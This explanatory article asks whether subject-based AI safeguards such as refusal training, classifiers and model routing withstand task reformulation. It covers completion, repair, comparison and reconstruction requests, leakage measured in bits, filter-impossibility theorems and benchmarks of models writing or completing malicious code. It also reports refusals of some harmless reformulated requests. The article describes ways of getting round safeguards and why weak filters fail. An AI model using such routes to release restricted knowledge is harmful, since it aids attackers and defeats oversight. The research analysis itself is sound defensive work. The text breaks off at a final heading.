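# Can restrictions on an AI model's subjects survive a change of task? Completion, repair, comparison and reconstruction

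## Restricting a model by subject, and changing the task instead

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast range of text and can help with most of the subjects in it. Developers restrict help with a few subjects where it could do serious damage. The two that get the most attention are offensive cybersecurity (breaking into computer systems, or writing programs that do so) and the parts of biology and chemistry relevant to weapons. A subject-based restriction is any rule or mechanism that withholds a model's help according to what a request is about. Task reformulation means asking for the same information or result through a different kind of task. For instance, someone who gets no answer to a question might ask the model to correct a document that contains a wrong answer. Developers need to know whether a restriction still holds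 after the task has changed.

Most dangerous subjects are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful purposes. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives two medical examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. In computer security, a scan that finds a flaw is as useful to an attacker as it is to someone trying to fix it. Developers therefore try to block part of a subject and leave the rest open.

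### How developers withhold help

One method is refusal training. After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further on examples of requests to decline, until it usually declines similar requests. OpenAI has added a variation for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. Refusal training is effective but imperfect. In tests of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them with no added instructions and 99.53% with the standing instructions of the Claude.ai app, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

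Those figures leave out the safety classifiers, a separate layer of smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how to build a pair. The researchers wrote rules in plain language that listed permitted topics (such as explaining high-school chemistry) and restricted ones (such as acquiring restricted chemicals). They had a language model generate requests and answers to match the rules, and trained the classifiers on these. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates p(y = 1 | t₁ … tₖ), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful given the first k tokens, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Adding the version intended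 for practical use increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

Anthropic screens Fable 5.1's traffic in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then assesses what was passed on, and its judgement and the probe's verdict together determine whether to block it. The system therefore judges subject first and makes finer distinctions afterwards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Each harmless request blocked this way is a false positive.

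Instead of refusing a blocked request, a system can pass it to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests about offensive cyber techniques currently go to Claude Opus 4.8, and those about dual-use biology go to Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for an older coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with suspicious traffic routed to GPT-5.2. The user still gets an answer, though a less expert one, and the difference from a refusal can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports results from the testing company Vals AI for the original Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

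Developers also limit who can use less restricted versions of their models. Anthropic offers its strongest model to everyone as Claude Fable, and to organisations it has vetted as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards. OpenAI lets security professionals verify their identity so that they face fewer interruptions.

All these measures leave the capability in the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers set during training that hold everything a model has learned. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fired throughout the tests and Opus 4.8 did the work. Fable 5.1 still has the skill, so the restriction depends on the classifiers recognising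 each request that calls for it.

A developer can also try to keep the knowledge out of the model, either by omitting the subject from the training text or by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. If the knowledge is absent and not merely suppressed, rewording a request cannot retrieve it. The model may still be able to work out an answer from material the user supplies, and the tasks below all include such material.

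### Four ordinary kinds of task

Infilling means supplying a missing part of a text or program from what surrounds it. Programmers use it routinely. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes its models as having gone from tasks like auto-completing a few lines in a code editor to working alone for hours. Completion is a broader term that covers both infilling and continuing a text from where it breaks off.

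A repair task is a request to correct something faulty, such as a program with a bug, a muddled translation or a spreadsheet with wrong totals. A comparison task, which programmers call diffing, is a request to identify or explain what changed between two versions. Lawyers compare drafts of a contract, and engineers compare versions of code before they accept a colleague's changes. A reconstruction task is a request to restore a whole from fragments or a damaged copy. For example, an archivist may want the likely wording of a water-stained letter. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it advertised the model's ability to rebuild a web application's source code from screenshots alone.

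None of this is suspicious. Writers and programmers would have little use for a model that declined to repair or complete things, so a developer can't simply forbid those tasks.

### A museum guide with a secret

Suppose a museum devoted to a novelist has a guide, a language model that answers visitors' questions. The museum holds the manuscript of a mystery in which somebody burns a bundle of letters, and the last chapter reveals that it was the aunt. The museum has instructed the guide not to reveal the ending, so the guide politely refuses when a visitor asks who burned the letters.

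The visitor knows that one of four suspects (the aunt, the brother, the doctor or the housekeeper) did it, but has no idea which. Information theory can measure how much an answer reveals. Learning which of four equally likely possibilities is true takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a reply that carries 2 bits about who did it identifies the culprit.

| The visitor's request | A helpful reply | What the visitor learns about the ending |
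|---|---|---|
| Correct this summary, which blames the brother | The summary, now blaming the aunt | All of it: 2 bits |
| Only mark the errors in the same summary | "The last sentence is wrong" | It was not the brother: log₂ (4/3), about 0.4 bits |
| Complete this summary, which stops before the last chapter | A closing sentence that blames the aunt | All of it: 2 bits |
| Say how two summaries differ, one blaming the brother and one the aunt | "They name different culprits" | Nothing: 0 bits |
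| Say how they differ, and which is accurate | "The longer one is accurate" | All of it: 2 bits |

Correction can reveal the answer even when the guide changes nothing. If the visitor's summary had blamed the aunt, the guide would have returned it unchanged, and a visitor who knew that the guide corrects every error would have known that the aunt was to blame.

With completion, it matters where the missing piece comes from. If a partial summary already mentions soot on the aunt's gloves, a guide that had never read the novel could finish it plausibly, and so could the visitor. If the summary contains no such hint, the closing sentence has to come from what the guide knows. Reconstruction works the same way. The guide can restore a torn last page by reading carefully if most of the culprit's name is legible, but if there is a hole where the name was, it has to supply the secret itself.

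A plain comparison adds no facts about the ending, since the visitor already had both summaries. But that result depends on the subject. Anyone can see that one summary has "brother" where the other has "aunt". Two versions of a program are harder to read, and a model helps by explaining why the change matters. Anthropic notes in its published account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from seeing a security patch, the change that fixes a flaw. Both versions may be public while few people understand the difference, and the count of bits doesn't include a model's help in understanding it.

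### What a safeguard can judge

The museum could have its guide look at the subject of a request, the task, the content of the answer, or the likely consequence of giving it.

A ban on the subject is the broadest restriction. If the guide won't discuss the novel at all, it won't reveal the ending, but it also won't tell a child when the book came out. A ban on a task ("do not answer questions about the ending") is narrower, but a user can still learn the ending by having the guide correct a summary, because that doesn't involve asking a question.

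Judging the content of the answer works better. A filter that looks for the aunt's guilt would stop both the corrected summary and the completed one. But it would also stop a harmless reply to the comparison that only repeated the two names the visitor had supplied, and it would let through "The longer one is accurate", which names nobody. To get both cases right, the filter has to read the answer together with the request, as an exchange classifier does.

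The likely effect of revealing a book's ending depends on things outside the text. It would spoil the book for a school class about to start it, but not for a visitor who finished it last week. If the ending is printed on the back cover of every edition, refusing to state it protects very little.

Real safeguards mix these judgements, so "restriction by subject" only partly describes them. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four tiers, from prohibited to benign. Debugging is benign, and so is fixing flaws that someone has already identified. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's classifiers should block. Debugging malware is prohibited, so the same task can fall in the most permissive tier or the strictest, depending on what the user wants debugged. Anthropic also considers consequences. It aims to block the finding of vulnerabilities that other widely available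 models can't find, and is much less worried about the rest. For the high-risk tier, it says that legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation, but a classifier can't determine either from a piece of code.

The boundaries of these restrictions also change. Fable 5.1 lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which software usually ships. According to Anthropic's system card, this is because defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't. The restriction therefore relies on a guess about who users are, based on the material they bring. The guess seems sensible, but it will be wrong for defenders who have lost the source code and attackers who have stolen it.

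### Other ways around a restriction

Task reformulation is easy to confuse with disguise, splitting and false claims about the user. A visitor might disguise the forbidden question by putting it to the guide in a cipher, or by asking for the reply in one, but whoever decodes the message finds the original question. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, along with requests for answers that nobody could understand without seeing the request. A visitor might instead split the question into small, innocent ones about where each suspect was on the night of the fire, which can be detected only by looking at the questions together. Or a visitor might falsely claim to be the novelist's editor, and the remedy is to check the claim. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than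 Claude Opus 5 does.

A reformulated task may contain nothing to decode, assemble or verify. The request to correct the summary is complete and in plain language, and the visitor may be a student who really wants it corrected. Anthropic's tests for Fable 5.1 include a suite on covert influence campaigns in which the harmful work often looks like an ordinary job, such as debugging code or editing copy. People can combine all of these methods, but a test that mixes them can't show which one got past the safeguard.

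The word "reconstruction" is especially confusing here because researchers use it in two senses. It can mean restoring missing content, as with the torn page, which is a change of task. It can also mean that a user splits a forbidden request into fragments and has the model reassemble it before answering. This disguises the request without changing the task, so a model's weakness to it is little evidence of how the same model handles an archivist's damaged letter.

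### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Sharma and colleagues call one universal if it reliably works on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. It in effect turns the model into one without safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else. Anthropic adds a milder grade, the minor jailbreak, which gets a response that the classifier should have blocked, but only one that falls in the safety margin or the ambiguous area next to it. Anthropic classed the technique behind the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 as minor.

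How much a narrow jailbreak matters depends on how much information the user still needs. The museum is guarding a single fact, so one corrected summary defeats the restriction. Sharma and colleagues were concerned about non-experts trying to carry out long scientific processes. Such a person needs correct, detailed help at nearly every step and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a trick that works on one question out of many leaves most of the work undone. An expert who lacks only one step, like the museum visitor, may need only one correct answer.

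## Theoretical limits on filtering by subject

The museum guide kept the ending from a visitor who asked for it, and gave it away to one who wanted help with a summary. An argument that other subject-based restrictions will fail in the same way runs as follows:

1. There are permitted tasks that a model can't do well without restricted knowledge.
2. The model's answers to those tasks carry some of that knowledge.
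3. A safeguard that permits the tasks therefore releases it.

Many repairs need no restricted knowledge. A model can restore a missing bracket by following the rules of the programming language, without understanding what the program is for. To close a security hole, however, a model usually has to recognise what makes the code unsafe, which is also what an attacker wants to know. It could instead remove the hole without identifying it by rewriting the whole program from safe components, but the owner would then have to test everything again. Whether a repair requires restricted knowledge can therefore depend on how good a repair the user expects.

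*The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (Tai, 2026) proves a related result about filters that rewrite a coding model's prompts. If an original prompt and an altered copy both still determine the solution after filtering, the two filtered versions must share at least as much information as the solution contains. Tai studied small changes of wording rather than harmful requests, but in both cases a filter can't remove information a task needs and leave the task solvable.

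The conclusion follows only if the safeguard permits every instance of the task. A developer could allow most repairs and withhold the few that reveal too much, if the safeguard can recognise them.

### Ten bits in a corrected program

How much an answer reveals depends on its form and on what the user already knows. Suppose a program has 1,024 functions (blocks of code that each do one job), and exactly one contains a security flaw. A user who knows only this gives each function a 1/1,024 probability of being the faulty one. Naming the faulty function would convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so the safeguard blocks that answer. The user then asks for a corrected copy, and the model changes only the faulty function. Any tool that compares files will show which function changed.

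The amount an answer A reveals about the location L is their mutual information, I(L; A) = H(L) − H(L | A), where H(L) and H(L | A) are the user's uncertainty about the location, in bits, before and after seeing the answer. The corrected copy reduces that uncertainty from 10 bits to 0, so it reveals as much about the location as the refused answer would have. The copy also shows what a safe version of the function looks like.

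The amount revealed depends on what else the model edits and what the user already knows. If the model also made harmless edits to 31 other functions chosen at random, the user would face 32 equally likely candidates, and the copy would reveal 5 bits. A user who had already narrowed the search to eight functions would learn only 3 bits, even from a repair that changed only the flawed function. One who had read a public report of the flaw would learn nothing new about its location.

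Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a measure of leakage that gives more weight to answers that leave an attacker confident. If p is the probability the attacker assigns to the correct forbidden answer before seeing the model's response, and p′ is the probability afterwards, the leakage is p′ log(p′/p). Without the factor p′, a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 would count as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The clean repair still scores 10 bits, but the copy with 32 changed functions scores only 5/32, or about 0.16 bits. That score seems too low if the attacker can inspect all 32 functions in an afternoon.

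They also calculated how much benefit honest users would lose under a guaranteed limit on leakage. In one scheme, the system returns the model's answer with a probability equal to the permitted leakage divided by the worst-case leakage, and otherwise returns an empty response. With a limit of 1 bit, it would return the corrected copy one time in ten, so honest users would lose nine tenths of the benefit. Someone who asked ten times would have a 65% chance of getting the copy, so the limit has to cover all of a user's requests together.

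Their more general bound allows a system to be useful when honest users want to learn something different from what attackers want to learn. Repair is close to the worst case because the maintainer and the attacker want to know about the same flaw. The guarantee also requires a list of forbidden questions and a description of what attackers already believe, and no developer has a complete version of either.

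### A location is not an attack

Bits measure uncertainty rather than danger, so learning which of 1,024 functions contains a spelling mistake is worth 10 bits, the same as learning which contains a security flaw. Someone who learns where a flaw is may still have to work out how to trigger it, write a reliable exploit, find a target and avoid detection. One reply to the argument is therefore that a safeguard should account for how much of this work remains.

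Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, rate requests partly by "offensive action contribution", the share of an attack that the model handles. They assess this share by how much work remains, not just by the number of steps. A model that scans a private code base for common vulnerabilities makes a minimal contribution, and one that writes an exploit for any it finds makes a meaningful one. If it also finds targets and attacks them, that counts as full or near-full automation.

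By this standard, the 10 bits are worth fairly little by themselves. But how much work remains depends on the attacker's other tools. Mythos 5.1's near-perfect record of turning known Firefox crashes into exploits suggests that an attacker with a model that strong would have much less left to do. Linder and colleagues therefore rate a request by the most it could contribute to an attack by any reasonable route.

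The same repair may also remove the danger. If the owner is the only person running the program, installing the corrected copy makes the old flaw's location useless. But if thousands of organisations run the old version, the location stays valuable until they update.

A safeguard that could distinguish these situations could do better than one that had to treat them alike. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender who can both consult an AI system. A system that lacks situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of the circumstances in which it is giving advice) can't be maximally helpful to the defender without also being maximally harmful. Yet in some of these games, the system can give the defender the maximum help and the attacker none by choosing carefully what to reveal. *Information-Theoretic Reliability–Safety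 Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives a trade-off between reliability and safety whose limits depend on how well a model's internal activity distinguishes different kinds of input. If a maintainer and a thief submit the same file with the same request, a model can't tell them apart from the text alone.

### Judging an answer by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether any filter could reliably judge text by its meaning. They call this semantic censorship, as opposed to syntactic censorship, which only checks for patterns, such as words on a list. They define a censor as a function that leaves a text unchanged if it belongs to a set P of permitted texts, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one, such as a refusal.

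One of their results uses Rice's theorem, from 1953, which shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour falls in a given category, unless the category includes all behaviours or none. A filter therefore can't sort all programs into harmful and harmless without error. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A cautious filter could still block every program it can't clear, though it would also block many harmless ones.

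Another result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any transformation a user specifies to its output, and that a disguised forbidden text is still forbidden if the user can reverse the disguise. Any answer could therefore be a forbidden text in a code that the user knows, and the filter cannot rule this out. A consistent filter must then block everything or permit everything.

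This proof is about filters that see only the answer. A filter that also reads the request, such as an exchange classifier, may find the instruction to use a code there. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such filters. The museum guide's reply, "The longer one is accurate", would get past an answer-only filter without any code.

A list of specific secrets is much easier to protect than a whole subject. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched every answer for a fixed set of secret values leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while all the other defences eventually failed. Nobody could write such a list for a subject like exploit development, because the same knowledge can appear in endlessly many programs and explanations.

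The 2023 paper also shows how a user can assemble a forbidden output from permitted parts. It writes the output as w = S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are the parts and S is the structure that joins them. If a user gets each part in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one conversation at a time may find nothing to block. The argument is limited, however, because the user has to know the structure. For example, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet supplies the parts of every secret, but this doesn't help the user, who would have to know the secret already to put the letters in order. Repair is more favourable to the user, because someone with the faulty program already has the structure and 1,023 sound functions, and lacks only one piece.

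### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Safety classifiers have to check a lot of traffic quickly, so developers usually make them much smaller than the model they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case this difference in computing power makes filtering impossible.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. The standard puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two primes p and q. Anyone who knows p and q can shortcut this by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 5, q = 7, r = 2 and t = 5, the exponent 32 becomes 8, and both exponents give 11. Real puzzles use much larger primes and far more squarings.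 Cryptographers assume that nobody without the primes can avoid doing the squarings one after another, however many computers they have. They have also built puzzles on other assumptions, some of which may withstand quantum computers.

Ball and colleagues show that if such puzzles exist, then for any model M and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, one can construct a modified model M′ and a source of harmful prompts that M′ will obey. No filter that runs much faster than M′ can tell these prompts from the innocent ones, because only M′ has time to solve the puzzle inside. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Variants of the theorem defeat any filter that runs in polynomial time, a standard definition of efficient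 computation, but they require the attacker to share a secret key with the model or use the model's public key.

Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. It depends on a harmfulness oracle, a function that assigns every answer a level of harm and that neither the model nor the filter can consult. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in another formalism and makes the same assumption explicit. The proof constructs the oracle together with the model so that the harm stays hidden from any efficient filter. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

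Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reported that the results should hold for every filter-based system and all future technology. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the notes of a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, gives a narrower reading. The theorem's malicious model is a new construction wrapped around an honest model, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular deployed model can be jailbroken. It also doesn't rule out that a filter as powerful as the model could work.

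The narrower reading fits the theorem as stated, but Ball and colleagues give two reasons to worry anyway. First, an outside body that imposes a filter can't see inside the model, so the filter has to work for any model. Second, flaws that looked contrived have been exploited in practice. In 2016 an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

Neither reason applies directly to an ordinary repair request, which hides nothing. The difference in ability still matters, because a small classifier may detect only two similar versions of a function where the large model recognises that one fixes a security hole in the other. The theorems concern filters with no access to the model's internals, so they don't cover Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal activity.

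### Gaps in safety training

Another, less fundamental reason a learned safeguard can fail is that its training examples didn't include the task. In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave two explanations for failures of safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and some requests make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. General training covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can learn to carry out requests in forms it never learned to refuse. For example, if a model has seen many bug fixes but its examples of harmful requests were mostly questions, it might treat a harmful repair as an ordinary bug fix.

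Later work still uses this account but has not settled whether it is correct. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation.

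Mismatched generalisation and the information argument lead to different predictions. If the problem is a gap in the training examples, adding harmful repairs to them should help, and the model should still make harmless repairs as before. If an honest repair necessarily reveals the flaw, more training can only teach the model to decline the repair or do it less well. Each explanation could be true of different requests.

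In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training in the models of the time had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal normally begins. If an answer started in some other way, the training did little to stop it. This may matter for completion and repair, since a good answer to either often begins with the user's own text or code, where a refusal would be out of place. That is an inference and needs testing for each kind of task.

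*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, citing Qi and colleagues. In its design, the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer. The researchers compared the trained model with an unaligned one using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at each token. The difference was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. The model therefore bases its judgement on more than an opening phrase, but the answer still depends on a decision made before it. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier has an advantage here because it keeps checking the answer as the model writes it.

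### Cost, quality and detection

A worst-case theorem can establish that an attack exists without showing that it is practical. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found in tests on seven language models that the number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks. To find the one flawed function among 1,024, an attacker needs at least ten answers if each leaks 1 bit, and at least 1,000 if each leaks 0.01 bits. Revealing a model's reasoning or its token probabilities leaked about half a bit more per query and cut the median number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. Developers can therefore greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs by reducing leakage, even if they can't eliminate it.

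The theorems also assume that the answer is good. In the construction by Ball and colleagues, M′ answers the hidden request essentially as well as M would answer an open one, but a real model may do worse on an unusual task. If the model corrects the right function half the time and otherwise changes a wrong one at random, the corrected copy carries about 4 bits about the location instead of 10. An attacker who can test the result may recover some of the lost information, but one who relies on the model's judgement may not notice the mistake.

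A developer can also monitor an account over time. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues recommended treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring alongside filters. Monitoring could show, for example, that a user who seemed to be repairing their own program has submitted programs from forty unrelated organisations. Counting blocked requests may not be enough to reveal such patterns. In the 2024 experiments by Glukhov and colleagues, attacks that split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones typically took six exchanges and set off the filters at most about once in every three attacks. Linder and colleagues likewise regard judging single requests as necessary but insufficient, and call for additional controls that consider the combined effect of a user's requests.

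## Controlled tests of refusal across different kinds of task

If refusal training fails on tasks unlike its examples, a model should refuse a harmful request less often when it is presented as an unfamiliar kind of task. Researchers can test this by keeping the harmful aim fixed, changing the form of the request and comparing refusal rates (the share of requests the model declines). The two versions must otherwise match, because a hidden aim, a cover story or extra material in the second could also explain a lower refusal rate. Most of the tests below examine a model's own refusals rather than the classifiers that guard deployed products.

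### Writing malicious code and finishing it

In *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) directly compared refusal rates across tasks. They collected malicious programs from the code-sharing site GitHub and built a fixed set of 473 test requests. In 282, the model had to write a program from a description in words. In the other 191, it received malicious code and had to either fill a gap in it (100) or translate it into another programming language (91). Eleven models of the time, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, refused 40.36% of the requests based on descriptions and 11.52% of those based on code. They refused 15.36% of the completion requests and 7.29% of the translation requests.

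The gap is large, but the descriptions and code samples weren't matched pairs, so the two groups didn't cover the same programs. A hundred of the description requests included a jailbreak text from a public website. Without them, the average refusal rate for descriptions is about 43%, so those requests don't explain the gap.

The tasks also differed in how much help they requested. A model that writes a program from a description supplies all of it. In most of the completion items, the model had only a short passage to restore, 3.8 lines on average, and the researchers counted any completion as harmful, even when the added lines were innocent on their own. In the translation items, the user already had the complete program. A translation may be useful to someone who can't write the other language, but like the museum guide's plain comparison of two summaries, it adds little to what the user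 has. A model that refused in proportion to the help requested would also have refused the translations least. The design can't rule this out, though it seems unlikely that models in 2024 weighed requests this carefully.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the training gap discussed above, that the examples used in safety training contain almost no code. The other is that long inputs distract a model from safety, which they support with percentages that fall steeply as the completion inputs get longer. However, the percentages for each task add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of that task's refusals rather than refusal rates. Short inputs may account for most refusals only because most inputs were short.

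Later work doesn't settle whether code is a weak spot. In *CIBER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write and run code, code was not the form of input that agents handled worst. In *PurpCode* (2025), Liu, Diwan and colleagues trained a coding model to reason about safety rules. Their training prompts about insecure code covered completing and editing programs as well as writing them. The finished model was safer than several leading models on cybersecurity tests, and the training made it refuse fewer harmless requests. We would expect this result if the problem is missing examples, but we can't tell from an overall score whether the completion and editing prompts made the difference.

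### Changing the wording and keeping the task

*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) introduced MalwareBench, a set of 320 requests for malicious software, each reworded in 11 adversarial ways to make 3,520 prompts. Across 29 models, average refusal fell from 60.93% for the original requests to 39.92% for the reworded ones, according to the abstract. The detailed results give 49.65% for the reworded prompts, which would make the drop about half as large. Three automated judges scored the same answers at 45%, 63% and 41%. The choice of judge therefore changed the score by about as much as the adversarial rewording did, even using the abstract's larger drop.

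Most of MalwareBench's rewordings disguise a request or surround it with a false context, so they don't show how a model responds to a plain request to fix something.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test, run in August 2026. It used 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violence. Each request had its original English wording and four reformulations: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The researchers prepared every version in advance and sent identical text to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Some earlier studies had the model under test do the translating, so their results depended on its translation skill as well as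 its safety.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all 9,250 answers on whether the model refused and whether it gave operationally useful harmful content. To check these judgements, a person labelled 185 answers without seeing Claude's verdicts. The person and Claude agreed on unsafe content with κ = 0.86, where κ measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. A second automated judge, GPT-4o, agreed with Claude less on a sample of 250 answers (κ = 0.67).

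No form consistently led to the most unsafe answers. Averaged over the five models, the share of unsafe answers was between 8% and 13% for every form. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a reformulation and the original wording showed a statistically significant difference, and in most of those six, the reformulation led to fewer unsafe answers.

But different requests failed in different forms, so a test with one wording misses some of the unsafe answers that a user could get by trying all five forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 14.9% of requests unsafely in the original wording, and no other form had a higher rate, yet it answered 27.8% unsafely in at least one of the five forms. If failures in the five forms had been independent, that figure would have been about 42%, so requests that failed in one form tended to fail in others too, but not always. Depending on which of the five models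 was tested, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form.

Chance doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models at the lowest randomness setting, and none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe. A change of meaning doesn't explain much either. The judge found that the indirect versions kept the harmful intent only 82.4% of the time, against 92% to 94% for the others, because some had become abstract questions. Dropping every version that had lost the harmful intent reduced the union for Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 27.8% to 25.9%.

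The models were also inconsistent with harmless requests. When Zhou and colleagues reformulated 250 of these in the same ways, between 6% and 18% were answered in their original wording but refused in some other form. The harmless requests covered different topics from the harmful ones, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that changing a request's form affects these models' decisions in general and doesn't just weaken their safeguards.

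All five forms pose much the same task, so the study doesn't test task reformulation. It does show how easily a small test of reformulation could mislead. If a researcher compares one question with one repair request and the model refuses only the question, it might still have answered the question if it had been worded differently. A convincing test needs several wordings of each task, and refusals need to vary more between tasks than between wordings of the same task.

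### Harmful work described as technical steps

Programmers usually tell a coding agent (a model that can write, edit and run code over many steps) what to do but not why. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues at Purdue University (2026) studied what happens when a harmful request takes that form. They generated about 2,200 requests from across cybersecurity that would produce something harmful but don't mention a malicious purpose. Each describes operations that may look legitimate separately. A panel of language models checked that the harm was real and that the text didn't state it.

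The team tested nine agents on OpenHands, a platform for running coding agents, and found that safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity. A safeguard that checked each step caught significantly more harmful work than one that relied on the agent refusing the initial request, though it still missed a non-trivial fraction. Having the agent imagine its actions and their likely consequences before acting achieved a meaningful part of the same improvement. Where this helped, the agent could apparently recognise the harm but hadn't done so from the request alone.

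*LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents in real operating systems, includes a similar experiment. The agent had to state the concrete effect of an action before taking it, and refuse if the effect was harmful or the request malicious. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71.51% to 18.23% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, and from 40.64% to 9.97% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Requests that involved running code remained the hardest to stop. The success rates don't measure whether the instruction also made the agents refuse more legitimate work.

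These results are more encouraging for restrictions by subject than the refusal rates in RMCBench, because they suggest that some failures occur because the agent doesn't consider consequences, and that developers can fix those fairly easily. But the Purdue team's main findings compare areas of cybersecurity and types of safeguard, so they don't show how much more often an agent would have refused the same job if its purpose had been stated. It's also unclear how many of the requests an agent ought to refuse, since a penetration tester (someone paid to break into a client's systems) might send some of them word for word.

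In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues divided eight offensive tasks into harmless-looking steps and found that ten models rarely refused the steps. Their experiment tests the effect of splitting a task rather than changing the kind of task.

### Completion interfaces and newer models

In a much larger study, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues tested 32 open models from 13 families on about 22,000 prompts from five safety datasets. They also examined eight commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A safety classifier judged each response nine times, and they used the majority verdict. They concluded that text-completion interfaces, which continue a given text instead of replying to a message, carry safety risks that need their own safeguards. This conclusion is about the interface rather than the task,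 since a user can also ask for a missing paragraph in an ordinary chat.

The study also found that, under the strongest attack tested, a Mistral model from December 2025 had an attack success rate 40.2% lower than one from September 2023. But three models released between July and September 2025 did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, which was over a year old by then. Newer models are therefore not always safer, and results for 2024 models are weak evidence about whether 2026 models are safe. Nobody seems to have repeated RMCBench's comparison on current models.

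### What a missing refusal is worth

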